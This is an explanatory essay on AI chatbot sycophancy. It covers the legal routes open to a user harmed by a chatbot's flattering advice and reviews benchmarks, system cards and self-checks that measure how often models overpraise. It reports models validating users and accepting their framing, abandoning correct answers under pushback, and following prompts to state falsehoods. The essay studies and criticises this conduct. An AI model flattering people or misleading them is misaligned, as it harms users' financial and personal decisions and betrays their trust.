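The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*).

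Lawyers describe the ruling differently. National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot was a product, while an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, says the question remained open. Conway decided only whether the claims could go ahead, and the case settled before anyone had to prove them. Her decision doesn't bind the California courts.

Conway's distinction would affect how the would-be bookkeeper framed a claim. Complaining that the chatbot was wrong to call this plan brilliant would be an objection to an idea, while showing that the company had trained a chatbot that calls nearly every plan brilliant would be an objection to a design. Their best evidence would therefore be a test of the chatbot on a thousand plans of varying quality, not the reply they had relied on.

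US courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot is like the encyclopedia when it discusses bookkeeping in general, but more like the chart when it processes a user's figures and tells them what to do.

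California's social media cases are a closer precedent, but a discouraging one for strict liability claims. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims go ahead. That same year, a federal judge in California instead considered whether each disputed feature was a product. Under that approach, a court might classify ChatGPT's memory differently from its advice.

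Plaintiffs can also win by proving negligence when a court won't apply product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California case in which the court declined to extend product liability to Meta and YouTube, but a jury found in March 2026 that they had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users.

OpenAI might also argue that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects chatbot replies as speech. Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts her ruling with one in Georgia that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.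 Even if chatbot output is speech, people can sue over some kinds of speech, including fraud, so the defence would not protect every flattering reply.

AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system writes the praise.

### Why losing only money is different

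Even if every court agreed that chatbots were products, the would-be bookkeeper would probably lose a product liability case, because strict liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product, but not purely financial losses. California adopted this limit, called the economic loss rule, in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). Someone who breaks a leg on a defective ladder can recover lost wages because the injury caused the loss, but someone whose new ladder is merely useless has to rely on contract law.

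The rule usually applies to negligence too. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of people from their homes, local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage could not recover their lost income. The court worried that there would be no sensible place to stop, since every business that dealt with them would also have lost money. Chatbot advice raises the same worry. If the would-be bookkeeper could sue for the $60,000, perhaps the landlord who lost a tenant could sue too.

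But that worry is weaker for a chatbot's own users than for strangers, because the company knows who they are and what it told them. Courts sometimes make an exception where two parties have a "special relationship", as some professionals have with the people they advise. To qualify, the would-be bookkeeper would have to persuade a judge to accept in law something like what Lange and Erickson argue for in ethics. That would be a large step for a judge when the chatbot tells all its users not to rely on it alone.

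### Negligent misrepresentation

A claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover purely financial losses. The claimant must generally show that someone carelessly gave them false information in the course of business, intending them to rely on it, and that they lost money by reasonably doing so. For example, a surveyor who misstates the size of a plot can be liable to the buyer.

The law usually requires the information to be factual. If the chatbot said that the savings would last two years, it made a false statement of fact, although the company could reply that anyone can do the sum. "Brilliant" is an opinion, and courts usually treat such praise as something people should not rely on. They make exceptions for opinions from someone who claims special expertise, but a general-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer does not easily fit that exception. The law therefore offers more help with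 sycophancy about facts, which users can often check, than with sycophancy about ideas.

The would-be bookkeeper couldn't easily complain about what the chatbot left out, because they already knew they had no customers. They might instead claim that the company concealed its chatbot's tendency to flatter. In the social media cases, Judge Kuhl allowed a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta to proceed. The bookkeeper would have to prove that the company knew about the flattery and hid it. That would be difficult against OpenAI after April 2025, when it began publishing accounts of the problem, but easier against a company that had found the same fault in private tests and said nothing.

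### Consumer protection and the attorneys general

Consumer protection law better suits a company that misleads many people a little. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A company would argue that the would-be bookkeeper could have avoided the loss with an afternoon of phone calls, but the commission could answer that no user can find out how often a chatbot praises bad plans.

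Individuals can't sue under the federal law, but many states have similar laws that let them. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Madden and Brooks both invoke, mostly lets people recover what they paid the company. The would-be bookkeeper might get back a few months' subscription fees, but not the savings spent on rent and groceries.

State attorneys general have more power. In December 2025, more than 40 of them warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state laws. They asked for safety tests, outside audits and notices to users who had received harmful replies, much as Nguyen, Meyer and Levine had proposed a month earlier. The letter itself could not compel the companies to do any of this.

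Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight more states sued the company on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency.

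Most of the harms they describe are physical or could become physical, such as encouragement of suicide, but they also mention financial harms, including poor tax advice. The accusation closest to the bookkeeping case is that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". A court could agree without deciding whether one person's plan had deserved praise. These are still allegations, and winning such a case would not necessarily compensate anyone who had followed bad advice.

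### Rules for investment advisers

Human financial advisers face stricter rules, but the federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers only people paid to advise others about securities, such as shares and bonds. A person who charged a fee for the same cheerful advice about resigning to start a bookkeeping business would not need to register as an investment adviser, because that advice is not about securities.

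The law is less clear if the user asks how to invest the $60,000. The Act excludes genuine publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that gave everyone the same advice. A chatbot that recommends a portfolio based on one person's age and savings gives more personal advice. But general-purpose chatbots don't exist mainly to give investment advice, and it is unsettled whether their makers count as advisers.

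A registered adviser must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts, which would rule out some of the incentives critics find in chatbots. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they used with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Investment Advisers Act would also be of limited use to someone who had lost money, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients can cancel an unlawful advisory contract and reclaim their fees but can't sue under the Act for damages.

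### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it can also apply to older products that are substantially updated. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

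The directive makes some claims easier. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A company's terms of use can't exclude its liability, but a court can reduce the damages if the user was also at fault. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Someone in Germany with an experience like Madden's could therefore claim for a diagnosed illness and the financial losses it caused.

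The would-be bookkeeper would still get nothing under the directive, because its preamble says that purely economic loss does not trigger liability and that information is not a product. The EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company may argue that its replies are information too. The user would answer, as in *Garcia*, that the defect lies in the software that produces them.

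Users in Europe can still sue under national laws on contracts and negligence, which vary by country. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make claims over careless uses of AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would go further than the European directive. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbots sue developers. As introduced, it also counts financial injury as a harm, which would remove the main obstacle to a claim for the $60,000.

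The would-be bookkeeper would still have to show that the design was defective and that a candid chatbot would have changed their mind. Techdirt's worry that liability creates perverse incentives would also apply to the bill. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, Hawley would have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring from the Senate.

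## How far it helps to know which models flatter

Since the would-be bookkeeper probably couldn't recover the $60,000 through the law, they have good reason to look for a chatbot that flatters less. Models differ a great deal in how much they flatter, but most published comparisons cover older models, other kinds of questions, or versions of a chatbot that ordinary users never see.

### What the public tests measure

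*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the public test closest to the bookkeeping question. GPT-4o judged whether 11 models' replies to requests for advice validated the user, were indirect or accepted the user's framing. A model's score on each measure is its rate minus the rate in replies written by people. On average, the models validated users in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, a score of 50 points. For framing, the rates were 88% and 60%. A reply that never asked where the bookkeeper's customers would come from would probably count as accepting the framing.

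ELEPHANT also includes 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong, 3,777 statements that rest on a questionable assumption, and 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. In the quarrels, a model fails if it tells both parties they are not in the wrong.

SycoDrift, the test set that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to study personalisation, includes messages about the user's own abilities or work. But each model replies only once to each message, so the test can't show what happens when a user objects.

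SycEval asks only factual questions, about mathematics and medicine, and challenges the models' answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. According to a summary by the United Nations University, rebuttals that cited sources were the most likely to make models abandon correct answers. The test would not detect praise, such as a model calling a user's plan "brilliant".

| Test | What the model receives | What counts against it | Newest models tested |
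|---|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT | Requests for advice, quarrels, questionable assumptions | Validating, hedging or accepting the user's framing more than people do; siding with both parties | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| SycoDrift | Messages that invite undeserved agreement | Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| SycEval | Factual questions, followed by rebuttals | Changing the answer to suit the user | GPT-4o and models of the same period |

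None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. A more current leaderboard, Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, had tested 164 model variants by June. It gives models 100 nonsensical or logically broken requests and records whether they object. Claude Opus 4.8 led, clearly objecting to about 95% of them. But a model that catches every broken premise could still overpraise a coherent plan, such as one to keep books for restaurants.

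Even within ELEPHANT, models rank differently on different tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best overall, and it validated people who had behaved badly about as often as human commenters did. But when people wanted advice, it validated them 52 points more often than humans did, slightly worse than the average model. GPT-5 had some of the lowest scores for advice but the highest for accepting questionable assumptions. A would-be bookkeeper who chose Gemini for its ranking would probably still have received warm words about the plan, but with a better chance of having the plan's assumptions questioned.

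### The tested model and the one in the app

Researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection that lets programmers send messages to it directly. The public uses an app or website, where the company may add a system prompt and other features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same ELEPHANT posts about quarrels through both routes. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and combined four measures of sycophancy:

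| Chatbot | Sycophancy rate through the API | Sycophancy rate on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude had the lowest rate through the API but the third lowest on the website, while DeepSeek went from last place to second. Someone who chose a consumer chatbot by its API score could therefore have chosen badly. This problem is general, because 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs, according to a review that Klem and Peters cite.

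The combined rates include behaviour that can be appropriate, such as validating someone's feelings, so 81.6% doesn't mean that four in five of ChatGPT's replies were bad advice. The study also couldn't identify which features of the websites caused the differences.

Chance plays a part too. Klem and Peters sent each message to each website three times, in separate conversations. On the measures that an AI judge scored, it gave all three replies the same verdict in about 76% of cases. In the rest, whether a user got a sycophantic reply depended on which of the three they saw.

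### What the companies publish

Companies can test their finished products more thoroughly than outsiders can, but in their reports they mostly compare new models with their own older ones. In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds that "wet blanket" replies, which are too negative, became somewhat more common.

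A newer model can be less candid in some respects than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed system prompts that told it to make false statements when these seemed to do little harm. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself.

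OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The card warns that its scores generally can't be compared directly with those in previous cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test questions change. Readers therefore can't expect OpenAI's safety scores to be comparable with Anthropic's either. Google described Gemini 3 as less sycophantic when it launched the model in November 2025, but that doesn't show how Gemini compares with Claude or ChatGPT.

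Ye and colleagues compared the rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models and found that the companies define sycophancy somewhat differently. OpenAI treats it mainly as a failure to give accurate information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. Neither company clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or omission, so a reply that never mentions the missing customers might not count as sycophancy under either set of rules.

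A single rate can also combine different faults. Anthropic judged guidance conversations by whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly, according to criteria quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A model that held firm but overpraised people could have the same rate as one that praised fairly but gave way.

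A customer therefore can't use these reports to choose between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. At most, they show whether a company thinks its own product is improving.

### Why a better ranking would protect only partly

An up-to-date ranking of the consumer versions might still mislead the would-be bookkeeper if it measured only how often they agree with false claims, because praise and agreement with false claims can change independently. Cheng and colleagues give an example from Meta's Llama models. In earlier tests, the smaller model had shown about twice as much factual sycophancy as a larger one, but the two scored similarly on ELEPHANT.

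A ranking also depends on which AI model judges the replies. On each ELEPHANT measure, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human experts on at least 83% of examples. Random mistakes would mostly make differences between models harder to see, but a judge that misread one company's style could move that company up or down the ranking. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other AI judges, which is reassuring, though those judges may share some of GPT-4o's biases. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who haven't measured how people perceive the replies should use a more modest term than sycophancy, such as "agreeableness bias".

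Even an accurate score can soon be out of date, because a model can change while keeping its name. ELEPHANT's result for GPT-4o comes from the November 2024 version, so it doesn't describe the version that OpenAI withdrew for flattery in April 2025. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

The tested chatbot also lacks the user's saved memories and profile. A profile can make some models much more agreeable, so two people could have different experiences with the same top-ranked product.

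Few people are likely to check a ranking before asking a chatbot whether to resign, because many use whatever chatbot came with their phone or job, and most of the results are in research papers. Those who do check will learn how readily their chatbot flatters, but not whether their plan is good. Someone who wants to keep books for restaurants may discover that "brilliant" was empty praise and still not know whether restaurants need a bookkeeper.

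### Checks a user can run

A user can instead test the chatbot on the plan itself, for example by presenting the plan as a stranger's. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which models deferred more to opinions stated in the first person than in the third. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote ELEPHANT's messages in the third person, GPT-4o still validated people who were in the wrong more often than humans did, but the gap fell from 76 points to 32. For ordinary advice, the gap fell only from 56 points to 45. The rewriting, which leaves a one-sided story one-sided, also made GPT-4o slightly more likely to accept the framing of people who were in the wrong.

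Telling the chatbot to be impartial has unpredictable results. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to ignore which party to a dispute was the user. This had little effect on a small Qwen model and only slightly reduced GPT-4.1's bias. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. A person who got a harsh verdict after such an instruction wouldn't know whether the plan or the instruction had caused it. Naveed and Fain got better results with the instructions they tested, but they tested them on factual questions.

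Users can also argue the opposite side and see whether the chatbot changes its verdict. On average, the models in ELEPHANT told both parties to a quarrel that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 68% for the smallest Llama model. If a chatbot endorses whichever choice the user seems to favour, its approval doesn't show which choice is better. A verdict that stays the same is a better sign, though it could still be wrong.

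A third way to test the plan is to ask why it would fail before stating a view. GPT-4o accepted advice-seekers' framing 34 points more often than people did, but 9 points less often than people when Cheng and colleagues asked it for two opposite perspectives. In SycoDrift, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that showed a lot. The messages differed in other ways too, so openness may not explain the whole gap. Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied had worked out a similar rule of asking neutral questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. However, every plan has possible objections, so a list of them doesn't prove that a plan is bad.

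These checks work best with memory off, because a chatbot that has stored months of remarks about starting a bookkeeping business may guess that the "stranger" is the user. Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models automatically took the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. A score of 100 meant that a model completely resisted doing so. GPT-4o mini scored 83 without memory and between 43 and 51 with four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88 to between 56 and 67. The models seemed to give stored memories too much weight, even when the memories had little to do with the question.

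Hu and colleagues wrote their questions to invite agreement and used older models with add-on memory systems, so the effect in today's apps may be smaller. Turning off memory also removes useful facts, such as a user's debts or dependants, which the user then has to supply again.

Asking several chatbots is a weaker check than getting several independent opinions, because all 11 models in ELEPHANT validated advice-seekers at least 29 percentage points more often than people did.

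A person with no stake in the decision can add knowledge the chatbot lacks. A bookkeeper in another town, for example, would know how long it takes to find customers and wouldn't fear a new competitor. But even the human replies in ELEPHANT accepted the user's framing 60% of the time, so it helps to ask a specific question, such as how many customers the bookkeeper signed in their first year.

Most of this evidence is about what chatbots write, not what users decide. The experiment with survival scenarios suggested that better replies don't always lead to better decisions. Users still have to act on the criticism they get.

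### Testing the bookkeeping plan

The would-be bookkeeper could run several of these checks in fifteen minutes. With memory off, they open a new conversation and describe a person who has $60,000, spends $4,000 a month, has no customers and is considering leaving a salaried job to keep books for restaurants. They leave out the lifelong wish, which doesn't affect whether restaurants will pay, and don't reveal which choice they prefer. They first ask for the most likely reasons the plan would fail and what would have to be true for it to succeed. Then they ask the chatbot to choose between resigning now and waiting for customers.

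Next, they open two more conversations and give the same facts in the first person, adding in one that they are eager to resign and in the other that they would rather stay. If the chatbot tells the stranger to wait, the eager user to resign and the reluctant user to stay, its advice has followed the user's wishes, and they should disregard it. Because replies vary by chance, it is worth running each version two or three times before drawing that conclusion.

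The answer about what would have to be true for the plan to work is more useful than the verdict, because the user can check it. Suppose each restaurant would pay $625 a month, the average in the earlier example of eight contracts worth $5,000. The business would need seven restaurants to cover $4,000 a month. If the first signed up after four months and another every four months after that, the savings would fall to $500 just before the seventh signed up. If each took five months instead, the money would run out in the 20th month, when the business had only three customers. Tax and business expenses would make both cases worse.

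The would-be bookkeeper needs to know whether they can sign a new restaurant at least every four months, which is a much better question than whether the plan is brilliant. They can start to find out by trying to sign one before they resign.

### Who should publish the scores

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some users want developers to disclose that their chatbots are sycophantic. Companies can best provide figures, because they can test the consumer version before release, with memory on and off, and can study real conversations. But they can also choose a test that makes their chatbot look good, and critics can quote the rates against a company that publishes real ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had done the most public work on sycophancy of the leading AI companies. The resulting figures don't show that Claude flatters people most.

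Independent testers have less reason to favour a company. Klem and Peters have released the software they used to test the websites, along with 57,000 replies, so others could repeat the comparison as models change. But a company can disrupt such testing by redesigning its website or blocking automated visitors. Outsiders also can't see how a chatbot behaves when it uses the memories it has stored about millions of real users. Ye and colleagues note that the reductions in flattery OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed still need independent evaluation.

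Regulators could combine these strengths by requiring companies to run a common test on the versions people use and to let outsiders check the results. They would first have to decide what to measure. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". As Ye and colleagues point out, a company can't comply without knowing which behaviours have those effects. Experts disagreed a lot in Ye and colleagues' survey, so they might not settle this quickly.

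A useful disclosure would give separate scores for accepting false claims, overpraising plans and discouraging sound ones, and state the version and date of the test. It could also show how much the wording of a question matters, as *SyPS* (2026) does by asking models the same questions in neutral, confident and validation-seeking forms. Some questions should stay secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass the test.

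Publishing such scores would shift some responsibility to users, though probably not much. Someone who quit their job relying only on a chatbot's praise would have less excuse if they had read that it overpraised 40% of bad plans. But they couldn't tell from the score whether the chatbot had overpraised their own plan, and Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that specific warnings did not reliably weaken flattery's influence. The company would also bear more responsibility, since it could hardly claim ignorance if it published a poor score and then left the chatbot unchanged.

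*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* reports that some users already worry about people being blamed for a model's limitations. It also notes that the most vulnerable users, such as those who are isolated or have mental health problems, may be the least likely to learn about those limitations on their own. A less flattering chatbot would help them even if they never saw its flattery score.
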